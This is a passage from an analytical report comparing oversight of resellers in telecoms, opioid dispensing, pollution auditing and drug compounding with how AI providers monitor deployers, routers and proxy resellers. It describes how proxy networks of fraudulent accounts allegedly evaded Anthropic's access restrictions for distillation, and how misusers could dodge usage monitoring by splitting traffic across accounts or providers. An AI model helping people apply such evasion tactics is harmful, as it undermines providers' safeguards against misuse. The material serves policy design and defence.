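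Securus's second service passed this check because it sent consent records identical to those for the approved service. AT&T conceded that it could not tell the two kinds of request apart. The check could catch a company that forgot to send a record, but not one that sent a false record.

AT&T might have found the false requests by comparing Securus's phone lookups with its own call data. When Securus looked up a phone for the approved service, that phone should have received a call from an inmate at about the same time. AT&T carried its customers' calls, so it could probably have checked for one. A sheriff's search for a highway patrol officer would normally have had no matching call. The FCC does not mention any such comparison.

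AT&T carried out five audits or reviews between January 2016 and May 2019, but it claimed legal privilege over three and gave the FCC the results of only two. One of the two found problems with the completeness of consent records. The other found that LocationSmart was failing four of AT&T's security requirements and Zumigo eight. AT&T said these problems had all since been fixed. The security audit covered measures such as encryption and password expiry, which help keep strangers out but do not show whether an approved customer is using the data for its approved purpose.

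### AT&T's defence and the FCC's answer

The *New York Times* exposed Securus's second service in May 2018. AT&T cut Securus off that month but continued the wider programme for 323 days after the article. It decided to close the programme only in January 2019, after the news site Motherboard reported that a journalist had paid a bounty hunter \$300 to locate a phone. The phone's location had come through a different chain of resellers.

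AT&T told the FCC that the misuse was isolated, involving one errant service company with one bad customer. PhoneArena's *AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon say FCC was wrong to fine them* quotes AT&T's later argument, from November 2024, that Securus's breach of its use case was limited to 0.2% of AT&T lookup requests. AT&T added that the FCC had never shown that those lookups were illegal rather than a breach of Securus's contract.

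If the figure is right, nearly all the lookups were for approved purposes, and closing the programme in 2018 would have taken a useful service away from many people. But the low rate means that ordinary spot checks would probably have failed. If AT&T had picked 100 lookups at random and asked the phones' owners whether they had consented, then at a rate of 0.2% it would have had an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. It would have needed to check about 1,500 lookups for a 95% chance of finding at least one improper one. AT&T also could not have known at the time that the rate was so low, because it could not tell improper requests from approved ones.

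The FCC issued its order before AT&T offered this figure, but the order had already answered the claim that the misuse was isolated. In the FCC's view, Hutcheson's searches were only part of the problem, because every lookup by the second service was made without the owner's consent and was therefore unauthorised. The FCC also found AT&T's safeguards unreasonable, because they relied almost entirely on promises passed down a long chain of contracts and AT&T had made no meaningful effort to check whether the service companies kept them. After the exposure, AT&T could not make Securus cooperate with its investigation. This is probably the strongest point against AT&T's system, because the right to cut off a company is of limited use to a licensor that cannot see what the company is doing.

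The FCC arrived at a fine of \$57,265,625 by counting each of the 84 businesses that still had access more than 30 days after the article as a separate violation. It charged \$40,000 for the first day of each violation and \$2,500 for every further day, then added 25% for the seriousness of the conduct. AT&T replied that it had committed at most one continuing violation, for which the maximum fine was about \$2 million. Wireless Estimator's *‘Tracking device’ ruling* reports that in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the same counting method in a case against T-Mobile and Sprint.

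Two of the five commissioners dissented. Brendan Carr argued that the case belonged to the Federal Trade Commission, and that location services had moved to other suppliers of the same kind of data. The other dissenter objected, in a statement published by the FCC (2024), that the fines closed off one of the few sources of location data with legal safeguards, while thousands of unregulated apps could still collect locations from people's phones. That is a serious objection to closing the programme, but a weaker one to fining AT&T for how it had run it, because AT&T could have kept the programme and asked phone owners directly.

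### What the Supreme Court decided

AT&T and Verizon paid their fines and appealed. They argued, among other things, that the FCC had violated the Seventh Amendment, which protects the right to a jury in many civil cases. One appeals court agreed with AT&T and another rejected the same argument from Verizon. The U.S. Supreme Court resolved the conflict on 4 June 2026, ruling eight to one for the FCC in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*.

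The Court held that the FCC may find a company liable and set a fine without a jury, because the FCC's order does not oblige the company to pay. A company that ignores the order owes no interest and faces no penalty, and the FCC cannot use the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The Justice Department can decide whether to sue for the fine. If it does, it has to sue within five years and prove the case in a new trial, where the company can insist on a jury and the FCC's findings are given no weight.

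The justices did not consider whether AT&T's safeguards had been reasonable, or decide whether the carriers could get their money back. The FCC's orders had stated that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, and the carriers said this had misled them into paying. Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, thought the carriers had good reason to believe payment was compulsory.

The carriers have since tried to recover the money. The Next Web's *The Supreme Court will not help Verizon recover $47mn over location data* reports that in August the Court refused to amend its ruling to let Verizon pursue a refund. T-Mobile's request failed in December, according to Neenan's *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund* (2026). AT&T's request is still pending, and an appeals court will hear it on 2 February 2027.

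The ruling makes it harder for the FCC to punish a carrier that supervises its resellers badly. In *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects that the Justice Department's willingness to sue will matter more, especially when a large fine is in dispute. But the carrier's duty to take reasonable precautions has not changed. According to Wireless Estimator, the appeals court in the T-Mobile case accepted that the FCC could require carriers to verify consent rather than simply trust their customers.

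### Clouds, routers and a toy rabbit

AI models also reach many users through other companies, and cloud platforms are the largest authorised channel. A business can use Anthropic's models through Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, and deal only with Amazon. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to the business, and Amazon says in its documentation that first-time customers must describe their use case before they can use Anthropic's models. This resembles AT&T's procedure and has a similar weakness. Amazon has told Bedrock customers that model developers cannot see their prompts or the answers. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this privacy, but the developer then has to rely on Amazon to notice when a customer's product no longer matches its description.

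A model router, such as OpenRouter, gives customers access to many developers' models through one account and forwards each request to the right model. Routers save deployers from opening a dozen accounts, and some let customers connect accounts they already have with the developers. When a router uses its own account, however, the model provider may see one very large customer instead of thousands of small ones. If one of those small customers misuses the model, the provider may have to choose between tolerating the misuse and cutting off everyone, unless the router helps identify the customer responsible.

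The chain can also be so obscure that outsiders don't know whether it exists. In December 2025 PIRG published tests of AI toys, including Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, a talking rabbit advertised as using an OpenAI model. The toy discussed sexual practices with the testers. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo's traffic was reaching its models some other way.

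Alilo may have used a different model under OpenAI's name, as other toy sellers appear to have done, or it may have bought access from a supplier that had an OpenAI account. If it used a supplier, OpenAI's rules for children's products would bind the supplier, but Alilo might never have seen them. A flow-down term would fix this only if the supplier passed it on and cared whether Alilo obeyed. OpenAI could not threaten to close Alilo's account because, as far as it knew, Alilo didn't have one.

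Securus won approval for one product and then sent requests for another under the same approval. Nobody seems to have documented an AI deployer doing exactly this, so this part of the comparison is an inference for now. It would be easy to do, since a deployer can reuse the same credentials for any number of apps.

### Proxy networks

There is better evidence of unofficial resale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation and gives the company's account of how they got access to its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It says developers get round this by using commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other companies' models through large networks of fraudulent accounts.

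The 16 million exchanges came through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Proxy networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and made the developers' requests harder to find by mixing them with those of unrelated customers.

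The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, though some accounts must have been much busier than others. One dental practice with an appointment assistant would reach that average in about a day and a half, at the previous section's invented figure of 480 requests a day. A limit on each account's volume would therefore do little against a network of this kind. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as many accounts sending variations of the same prompt, and in DeepSeek's case from shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

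These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and Anthropic used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips. The post does not include any reply from the three developers or the records behind Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic describes the types of evidence it used, including network addresses and details attached to the requests, and says that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. It is easier to accept that the proxy networks existed than to accept the attribution to particular laboratories, because Anthropic can count its own accounts but has to infer who was behind them.

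Anthropic responded by building tools to detect coordinated accounts and by sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing indicators is especially useful here because a network that splits its traffic between several companies may look normal to each of them. Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent applicants had exploited most often. It said it was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for legitimate customers.

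Governments also have an interest in resellers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal covered rented computing power, so a business that only resold a model's answers would probably have fallen outside it. Resellers are a bigger problem for the order that Gizmodo reported in June 2026, under which Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic can ask its own customers about their nationality, but it cannot tell whether a reseller's users are foreign nationals if the reseller never asked them.

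### Comparing the remedies

The FCC suggested that AT&T could have verified consent directly with phone owners. A text message asking "Do you want Securus to know where you are?" would have ended the secret searches by alerting each target. Police with a real warrant could still have taken it to the carrier. However, some people would ignore the message, and a few would miss out on a service they wanted.

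An AI provider can buy the finished product and test it, though it usually has no equivalent of the phone's owner to ask. An investigator could say an unusual sentence to Alilo's rabbit, and OpenAI could search its records for that sentence. A match would identify the account that had carried the conversation, whoever owned it. No match would prove less, since the request might have gone through a cloud platform whose records OpenAI cannot search. The same test would work on a proxy service that sells to the public. The test costs little more than the product, so a provider could reasonably run it on every AI toy that claims to use its models.

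Requiring resellers to name their customers would help with hidden chains like the one Alilo may have used. Seeing a toymaker on a supplier's list would at least prompt the provider to ask about children. But AT&T already knew about Securus and had approved its use case. It lacked the names of Securus's own customers, the sheriffs and prison officials. The requirement therefore has to cover the people who decide how to use the product, and a reseller will resist giving that list to a provider that might approach its customers itself. The provider could let the reseller keep the list and produce a name only when there is a sign of misuse. Producing the name would have to be a firm duty with a deadline, given how little help AT&T got from Securus.

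With a pass-through identifier, each request carries a code for the end customer or product, which every company in the chain must leave intact. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers attach a code for each user, and recommend codes that do not reveal the person's name. If a router attached these codes, the provider could stop one user without cutting off thousands of others. The provider could also compare behaviour with a stated purpose. If Securus had needed a separate code for each of its services, it could not have sent searches for its second service without disclosing that service or lying about it.

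A dishonest reseller can falsify the identifiers it passes to the licensor. AT&T's consent records were a kind of pass-through identifier, and they gave the company false confidence. Identifiers are therefore most useful when the licensor can check them against data the reseller does not control, such as AT&T's own call records. An AI provider could check whether requests labelled as coming from a homework app arrive mostly during school terms, or whether ten supposedly separate customers send identical prompts.

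A limit on the number of resellers in a chain is the easiest of these rules to write. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 90% chance of passing on the terms and enforcing them properly. Three companies will then all do so only 73% of the time. Some loss at each step is likely, because each company knows less about the original licensor's concerns and has its own sales to protect. A rule allowing only one company between AT&T and the service provider would have removed 3Cinteractive from the chain, but it would not have stopped Securus, which could have bought from LocationSmart and sent the same false records. Such a limit also hurts small businesses that cannot get a contract with the licensor or its main resellers. It makes more sense for the most dangerous products, where a provider may want no resale at all. OpenAI already takes this approach with its vetted cybersecurity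 access.

The last remedy is to hold the licensor responsible for what its agents do. Under section 217 of the Communications Act, the act or failure of someone working for a carrier counts as the carrier's own, so AT&T could not escape its duty to obtain consent by giving the job to Securus. Nor would it have helped AT&T to say that Securus was not its agent, because then AT&T itself would have given locations to an outsider without the owners' consent. The FCC's method of counting adds to the pressure, since AT&T's fine works out at about \$680,000 for each of the 84 businesses. That is a good reason not to keep a reseller or service company that brings in less than that and is hard to supervise.

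No equivalent statute covers AI providers' usage policies in general. A provider could write a weaker version into its contracts by making authorised resellers pay for their customers' breaches. AT&T's aggregators had agreed to cover its losses from privacy violations, but their contracts gave nothing to the people whose locations the aggregators had sold. The provider can also recover only as much as the reseller can afford to pay.

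For authorised resellers, the most promising combination is probably an identifier for each end customer and a duty to name that customer on request, backed by test purchases. This would place little burden on honest resellers and would help the provider detect dishonest ones. Contractual duties are nearly useless against a proxy service, which has agreed to the provider's terms only under false names, so there the provider has to rely on test purchases and on comparing accounts. Making providers fully liable for every reseller's customers would give them the strongest incentive to investigate, but it could also lead them to drop small resellers. Some of those resellers' customers would then turn to open-weight models, much as location services turned to phone apps after the carriers left the business.

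## Monitoring use after access is granted

A business can pass every check when it applies and misuse the product a month later, so a licensor also has to look at what licensees do with their access. It can observe how much they use, the pattern of their use, the content of single orders or requests, and the outcome for other people.

| What the licensor observes | Controlled drugs | AI models | What it misses |
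|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Tablets a pharmacy orders each month | Requests an account sends each day | Serious misuse in small amounts |
| Pattern | One doctor's patients all filling the same combination | Near-identical prompts from several accounts | Licensees that vary their orders or split them between suppliers |
| Content | A single prescription | A single prompt and its answer | The purpose, when honest and dishonest users ask for the same thing |
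| Outcome | Overdoses | Complaints and news reports | Harm that nobody reports or traces to the licensee |

A simple check on volume would have caught the apartment-leasing subscriber at ChoicePoint. AT&T checked content, but Securus's consent records for its unapproved service were identical to those for its approved service. A licensor that combines several kinds of observation is harder to fool, but different people often hold the information from each. American opioid dispensing is the best-documented example of this division.

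### The pharmacist's corresponding responsibility

The federal rule in eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* (2026) gives pharmacists a "corresponding responsibility", alongside the prescriber's, for ensuring that a prescription for a controlled drug has a legitimate medical purpose. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription can face penalties, as can the person who wrote it.

A pharmacist cannot see into the doctor's consulting room, so the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) relies on warning signs, which it calls red flags. If a pharmacist ignores them, the agency can conclude that the pharmacy is filling illegitimate prescriptions and revoke its registration. The American Pharmacists Association describes a case in which the DEA accused one pharmacy of leaving five red flags unresolved:

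- an opioid, a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) and a muscle relaxant prescribed together;
- fast-acting opioids four times a day instead of slow-release ones twice a day;
- patients who travelled long distances;
- patients who paid cash; and
- prices above what the DEA considered the market rate.

The last two make sense as signs of resale, because a cash sale avoids an insurer's questions and a buyer who expects to resell tablets at a profit will accept a high price. But most red flags also have innocent explanations. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) cites a federal judge in West Virginia who pointed out that many patients there paid cash because they had no insurance, and that some struggled to find any pharmacy that would fill their prescriptions. FDA Law Blog's *Identifying and Resolving Red Flags* (2022) discusses another case, in which the government objected to round trips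 of 30 to 50 miles and the administrative judge found that allegation unproved. A pharmacist who treats every red flag as proof will also turn away patients with genuine prescriptions.

The GW centre's main complaint was that the DEA had never published a complete list of red flags. Pharmacists had to piece one together from past orders against other pharmacies, and nobody had told them how many flags were too many. A DEA supervisor testified that a definitive list was impossible because "the red flags change". The supervisor had a point, since a corrupt clinic could also use the list to avoid red flags, for example by telling its patients to use insurance. But honest pharmacists need the list more, because corrupt clinics can learn by trial and error which prescriptions get filled. The centre also found that the DEA had not provided enough evidence that its red flags predict abuse, which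 is a more serious problem than the missing list.

### Distributors and suspicious orders

Wholesale distributors know little about individual patients but can see how much each pharmacy buys from them. The DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) explains that federal law requires each registered company to design and operate a system to identify suspicious orders, and to notify the DEA when it discovers one. Suspicious orders include those that are unusual in size or frequency or that deviate substantially from a normal pattern.

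The DEA sets no thresholds for any of these. Many distributors set their own, with the advantage that a pharmacy cannot look up the number and order slightly less, as it could with an official limit. However, distributors earn money from every order they ship, so they have a reason to set their thresholds high.

A distributor can also hide a suspicious order by reducing or deleting it. Suppose its threshold is 20,000 tablets a month and a pharmacy orders 26,000. The distributor could cut the order to 20,000, ship it and report nothing, leaving a sales record that looks normal. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA’s manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing* explains that a court closed this gap in a case involving the distributor Masters Pharmaceutical. A distributor must report a suspicious order even if it reduces or deletes it. The pharmacy's attempt to buy 26,000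 tablets is the useful evidence, however many the distributor ships.

The pharmacy could instead order 13,000 tablets from each of two distributors, and neither would see anything odd. Only someone who receives both companies' figures can add them up. The DEA collects sales reports for many of these drugs, but it still has to act on what they show.

### The cases against the pharmacy chains

A pharmacy chain should be in the best position to detect improper prescribing, because its pharmacists read each prescription and its head office can see what one doctor has prescribed across thousands of stores. The federal government accused three large chains of having both kinds of information and failing to use them.

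In December 2024, the Justice Department alleged in *Nationwide Lawsuit Filed in Rhode Island Alleging CVS Knowingly Dispensed Controlled Substances* that CVS filled large quantities of prescriptions from doctors it knew to be engaged in "pill mill practices", meaning they issued prescriptions in bulk for no medical purpose. The department also alleged that CVS gave its stores too few staff for pharmacists to both meet their performance targets and check prescriptions properly, and that it stopped pharmacists from warning one another about particular prescribers.

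Walgreens faced similar allegations, including that it refused to share its data on prescribers with its pharmacists. At Walmart, pharmacists sent the compliance team thousands of forms explaining why they had refused prescriptions. DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026) summarises the government's account, in which the team did not analyse these forms. One director wrote that driving sales and patient awareness was "a far better use" of managers' time. If that is right, Walmart already had a good monitoring system in its pharmacists' reports but did not use it.

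All three companies settled. In April 2025, the Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million* announced a settlement of \$300 million, plus another \$50 million if the company was sold, merged or transferred before the 2032 fiscal year. Walmart agreed to pay \$50 million in August 2026. *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (Richer, 2026) reports the most recent settlement, from 13 October. CVS said that it strongly disagreed with the claims and admitted no wrongdoing. No court ruled on whether the federal allegations against any of the three were true.

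The companies' main defence was that nobody had told them the rules. CVS complained in 2024 of "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice". Walgreens said the government was enforcing arbitrary "rules" that appeared in no law or regulation (Fortune, 2025). This defence is reasonable in a case about one patient who paid cash, but much weaker against the claim that a company knew which doctors were running pill mills and kept filling their prescriptions.

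CVS had a better argument about proof. It asked the court to dismiss most of the claims because the government had not shown that the doctors behind more than 9,500 prescriptions had written them unlawfully (Gavin, 2025). A red flag is evidence about a prescription, but the offence depends on what the doctor was doing, and neither the pharmacist nor the regulator observed that directly.

Private and local plaintiffs have had mixed results against the same chains. Fierce Healthcare's *Walgreens will pay up to $350M in settlement with DOJ* reports that a federal appeals court threw out a \$650 million judgment against all three in February 2025. A Florida court ended a suit by hospitals after a jury deadlocked. Bloomberg Law's *Walmart, Walgreens, CVS Shed Florida Hospitals’ Opioid RICO Suit* (2026) reports that the judge thought harm to patients was too indirect a basis for the hospitals'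 claims. Her reasoning was about who may sue, so it does not show that the chains monitored their prescriptions well.

The federal settlements are more informative about monitoring than the lawsuits. Walgreens must check that its stores have enough staff to meet their legal duties, and must keep a system for blocking prescribers it learns are writing illegitimate prescriptions. Walmart must proactively monitor its pharmacies' dispensing patterns, evaluate suspect prescribers and run a hotline for employees and patients. The staffing term is particularly sensible, since pharmacists can't fulfil their duty to check prescriptions if they have no time to do it. Walmart's and CVS's new duties are only months old, so it is too early to tell whether they work.

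The hotline also has some precedent. Former employees brought the four whistleblower cases that the Walgreens settlement resolved, and another former employee sued CVS in 2019, five years before the government published its own complaint. Staff see things that never reach a sales database, such as a manager telling a colleague to stop asking questions. An AI provider could offer its deployers' employees a similar hotline for very little money.

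### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A licensor without enough staff can require licensees to hire an outside auditor. The danger is that the auditor will want to be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Plants with high pollution potential there had to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure emissions. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But people in the industry said that a report could cost as little as \$200 to \$300, which was often less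 than the cost of taking the measurements. The researchers inferred that auditors often had not taken all the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers randomly selected half the plants in each region and changed the arrangements in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
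3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat visit was 20%.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

The researchers also sent the agency to a sample of plants that had kept the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it, low enough to comply without looking too good. Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to file a false report, which would leave about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the result is not explained by replacing bad auditors with better ones.

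The plants also cut their pollution, since they now had reason to worry about auditors' reports. In a survey about six months after the last audit visit, average pollution at the plants in the trial was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest but real fall. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, as one would expect given that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

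The trial's main weakness is that the researchers introduced all four changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. A licensor that copied only the cheapest change, such as assigning auditors at random, would be guessing that it works without the others.

### Audits that AI deployers pay for

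An AI provider could use the same design for deployers that make decisions about jobs, loans or medical treatment. Every deployer would pay a fixed fee into a pool. The provider would assign the auditors and have a second firm repeat one audit in five, which would add about 20% to the cost. An auditor that made up its reports for all 15 of its clients would have only a 3.5% chance of having none of them repeated.

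The comparison is weaker in two ways. Gujarat's regulator did not sell anything to the plants, whereas a provider earns money from the deployers and may be happy with an auditor who finds nothing. It would be better for an outside body to assign the auditors, or at least to receive their reports. Pollution is also easy to measure a second time, but two competent auditors could read the same hundred conversations from a tutoring app and disagree about whether the app follows the rules. The second firm would therefore need to see the same sample as the first and apply written criteria. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other sectors.

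Auditors paid by their clients can still usefully check things that are hard to fake, such as whether a company employs the reviewers it claims to. But a provider should not treat a clean report as strong evidence if the deployer chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and could hire somebody else next year.

### How AI providers monitor API traffic

AI providers have an advantage over the DEA, because most requests pass through their own servers or those of a cloud partner. They begin with classifiers, which automatically score prompts and answers. Some can block an answer before the user sees it. Anthropic tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a policy violation. This is sensible, because a nurse asking about overdoses may trigger the same classifier as someone who wants to poison a relative.

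People then review some of what the classifiers flag. Google says it combines automated systems with human review to identify misuse of its generative AI products, including attempts to get round their safety protections. It notifies users once it has confirmed a violation, may restrict those who violate the policy repeatedly, and allows appeals. Google is describing its AI products generally here, and does not explain what happens to a business with thousands of users of its own.

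Investigators can also look at a whole account or several accounts together. Anthropic found the alleged distillation campaigns this way. In 2024 it described an internal tool called Clio, which groups conversations by topic and gives staff summaries instead of the conversations. Clio helped the company find a network of accounts generating text to manipulate search rankings. The accounts were plainly working together, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

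Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on some of the misuse they stop. These are useful because they describe methods that other companies can look for, and they show that account-level investigation catches people. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and most concern criminals, propagandists or government-backed hackers, so the reports reveal little about ordinary deployers that stretch the terms. They also cannot show how much misuse went unnoticed. Stricter enforcement might catch more of it, but Klyman points out that very strict enforcement can obstruct researchers and other beneficial users.

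### Harmless requests and missing records

Suppose someone asks a model for a cheerful three-sentence hotel review that mentions the breakfast. A guest who dislikes writing might ask for this, but a company that sells fake reviews, which Anthropic's policy forbids, would send the same request. The difference is whether anyone stayed at the hotel, and reading the prompt more carefully would not reveal that.

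The fake-review company becomes easier to spot when it asks about 4,000 hotels in one night. But it could hide the volume by spreading the work over 40 accounts, as the proxy networks did. It could also split the work between providers, asking one model for lists of hotel features and another to turn them into friendly prose. Neither provider would see the whole service, just as neither of the two distributors saw all the tablets.

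A provider can usually also check the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer sends along with users' requests. If a deployer applied as a travel agency but its system prompt instructs the model to sound like a different guest each time, the provider has good reason to ask questions. A careful violator will leave such instructions out, but many won't bother until they learn that the provider checks.

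All of this depends on having records, and privacy promises limit them. OpenAI has usually kept API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but some approved customers get zero data retention. A classifier can still check each request from those customers as it arrives, but nobody can later compare it with a thousand others. A company selling fake reviews has as much reason to ask for zero retention as a hospital does, so a provider should treat the request as part of the application and ask why the customer needs it.

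A provider could delete the text but keep totals, such as a record that an account sent 4,000 requests on Tuesday and that 98% were for reviews. This would preserve most of the useful pattern. The totals could still reveal something about a small customer, such as a law firm whose requests suddenly all concern one kind of lawsuit, so the provider should restrict who can see them.

When a cloud company hosts a model, the people who know what misuse looks like are separated from the records of its use. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, the model's developer cannot read prompts, although it has seen how people misuse the model elsewhere. The developer could give the cloud company its classifiers to run, and receive only totals and reports of serious cases. Whether this works would depend on the cloud company, which would be reporting its own customers.

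### How many flagged accounts are innocent

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it reads enough requests. Tern Desk, the fictional dental assistant, sends 5,760 requests a day, or about 173,000 in 30 days. If a classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless request in 100,000, Tern Desk would still have an 82% chance of at least one false flag during the month. A provider that investigated every flagged account would investigate nearly all its large customers, so providers need to look at how often each account is flagged.

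Suppose a provider has 100,000 deployers and a better detector that evaluates whole accounts. It flags 80% of the accounts that break the usage policy and 2% of those that don't. The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common violations are.

| Share of deployers in breach | Violators flagged | Innocent deployers flagged | Innocent share of flagged accounts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
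| 0.1% | 80 | 1,998 | 96% |
| 1% | 800 | 1,980 | 71% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1,900 | 32% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. In the middle row, a provider that automatically suspended every flagged account would cut off 1,980 honest businesses to stop 800 dishonest ones, and would still miss 200.

The provider could make the detector stricter. If the new version flagged 50% of violators and 0.2% of innocent deployers, and 1% of deployers were still violators, it would flag 500 violators and 198 innocent accounts. Only 28% of the flagged accounts would be innocent, but the provider would now miss 500 violators instead of 200. That might be a good trade if the violators were posting fake reviews, but a terrible one if they were attacking hospitals.

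Human review is usually better than either. At half an hour each, the 2,780 accounts flagged by the original detector would take 1,390 hours, or about 35 weeks of one person's work, which a large provider can easily afford. The reviewers, like those employed by deployers, should see the underlying material and have the authority to overrule the machine.

The provider also has to decide what to do while a flag is unresolved. Anthropic's policy allows it to act when it suspects a violation, which is necessary if an agent is in the middle of breaking into a hospital's systems. For most flags, questioning the deployer or temporarily capping its usage at the current volume would do less damage to the innocent majority. Questioning a guilty deployer warns it, so the provider should save its records first.

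Nobody outside the companies knows which row of the table is closest to the truth, and a provider that examines only flagged accounts cannot know either. It could find out by investigating a random sample of deployers. If it examined 300 and found none in breach, it could be about 95% confident that the true share of deployers in breach was below 1%, provided its investigators were good at recognising a breach. Any violators in the sample that the detector had missed would also show what it was failing to notice. The DEA could test its red flags similarly, by investigating random samples of prescriptions with and without them. This would partly answer the complaint that nobody has shown the red flags work.

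## Deciding when a modified product needs its own approval

A licensor usually checks a product in the form its maker supplies. If a licensee alters the product, the licensor's tests may not cover the version people use. Giving everyone who alters a product all the maker's duties would be too strict, since a pharmacist who left out a dye for one allergic patient would need the evidence required for a new drug. But if altering a product never brought those duties, a pharmacy could manufacture drugs on a large scale under a pharmacy's lighter duties. One in Massachusetts did this for years, until its injections caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis.

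### The New England Compounding Center

The New England Compounding Center (NECC) received its pharmacy licence in 1998. *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012*, a 2012 Senate HELP Committee staff report, explains that the company could compound drugs without running a full pharmacy, but needed an individual patient's prescription for each dose. It sold drugs in bulk instead, and eventually held licences to ship them to at least 45 states.

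The Department of Justice's *New England Compounding Center's National Sales Director Sentenced* (2022) describes how NECC hid this. Sales staff asked hospitals and clinics to send patients' names with their orders, but told them that the drugs would carry no names and could be used for any patient. Employees turned appointment schedules into prescriptions to show inspectors. Barry Cadden, the head pharmacist and a co-owner, set ratios of names to units ordered. The Department of Justice's *Owner of New England Compounding Center Sentenced for Racketeering* adds that some prescriptions were for "Michael Jackson" and "Diana Ross". The sales director admitted that the aim was to keep NECC's status as a pharmacy and avoid closer supervision by the FDA.

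In 2012 a fungus contaminated three lots of an injectable steroid, totalling more than 17,000 doses. The CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections* (2015) gives the final official count as 753 infections in 20 states and 64 deaths. In 2022 the Department of Justice put the deaths at more than 100, without explaining the difference. Cadden is serving the 174-month sentence a judge gave him in 2021.

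### Two regulators and no agreed boundary

The false prescriptions were plainly breaches. They went unpunished for so long partly because states supervised pharmacies and the FDA supervised manufacturers, but nobody had settled when a pharmacy became a manufacturer. GAO, Congress's audit agency, interviewed officials from the FDA, four states and the pharmacy profession for *Drug Compounding* (2013). One pharmacy organisation thought that making a month's supply of suppositories for regular customers was compounding, while shipping 10,000 sterile injections to 18 states might be manufacturing. There was no consensus about large-scale production without prescriptions.

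Court rulings had also made it unclear how much of section 503A still applied. The section, which dates from 1997, originally restricted advertising too. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down those restrictions on free-speech grounds but did not decide whether the rest of the section was still valid. One appeals court held that the whole section was invalid and another held that the rest still applied, so the FDA used different tests in different parts of the country. Compounders also refused to let inspectors in, citing a limit on the FDA's power over pharmacies that comply with state law. Between 2002 and 2012 the FDA needed 25 warrants to enter premises across all the products it regulates, and 11 of them were for compounders.

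The Senate HELP Committee reports that federal and state officials met in February 2003 to discuss whether NECC was a manufacturer or a compounder. The FDA had already found bacteria in 5 of 16 vials of the steroid that later caused the outbreak. The officials decided that NECC was a compounder, and the FDA left the case to Massachusetts, recommending that the state stop production until NECC could make its drugs reliably.

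The state board proposed a public reprimand in 2004. NECC's lawyer objected that it would prompt investigations in other states. In 2006 the board accepted a private agreement under which an outside firm evaluated NECC. The firm found NECC largely compliant. Six days later, a jury in another case convicted the firm's chief executive and its compliance officer of fraud.

The FDA sent NECC a warning letter in December 2006, more than two years after the inspection that prompted it, and took no enforcement action afterwards. In July 2012, Colorado's pharmacy board sent Massachusetts photographic evidence that NECC was shipping drugs without prescriptions. An official received the complaint by email but did not act on it while the company was still making the contaminated steroid.

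The committee blamed "bureaucratic inertia". That seems fair, since the state could have revoked the licence and nobody disputed the FDA's general powers over adulterated drugs. But the unclear boundary gave each regulator a reason to leave the decision to the other.

### A category between pharmacy and factory

Congress responded in November 2013 with section 503B, which created a new kind of licensee called an outsourcing facility. *FDA oversight of drug manufacturing and compounding* (Wosińska, Auchincloss and Bernstein, 2024) compares the duties of outsourcing facilities with those of compounding pharmacies and drug manufacturers.

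| | Pharmacy (503A) | Outsourcing facility (503B) | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a prescription for each patient | Yes | No | No |
| Needs FDA approval for each drug | No | No | Yes |
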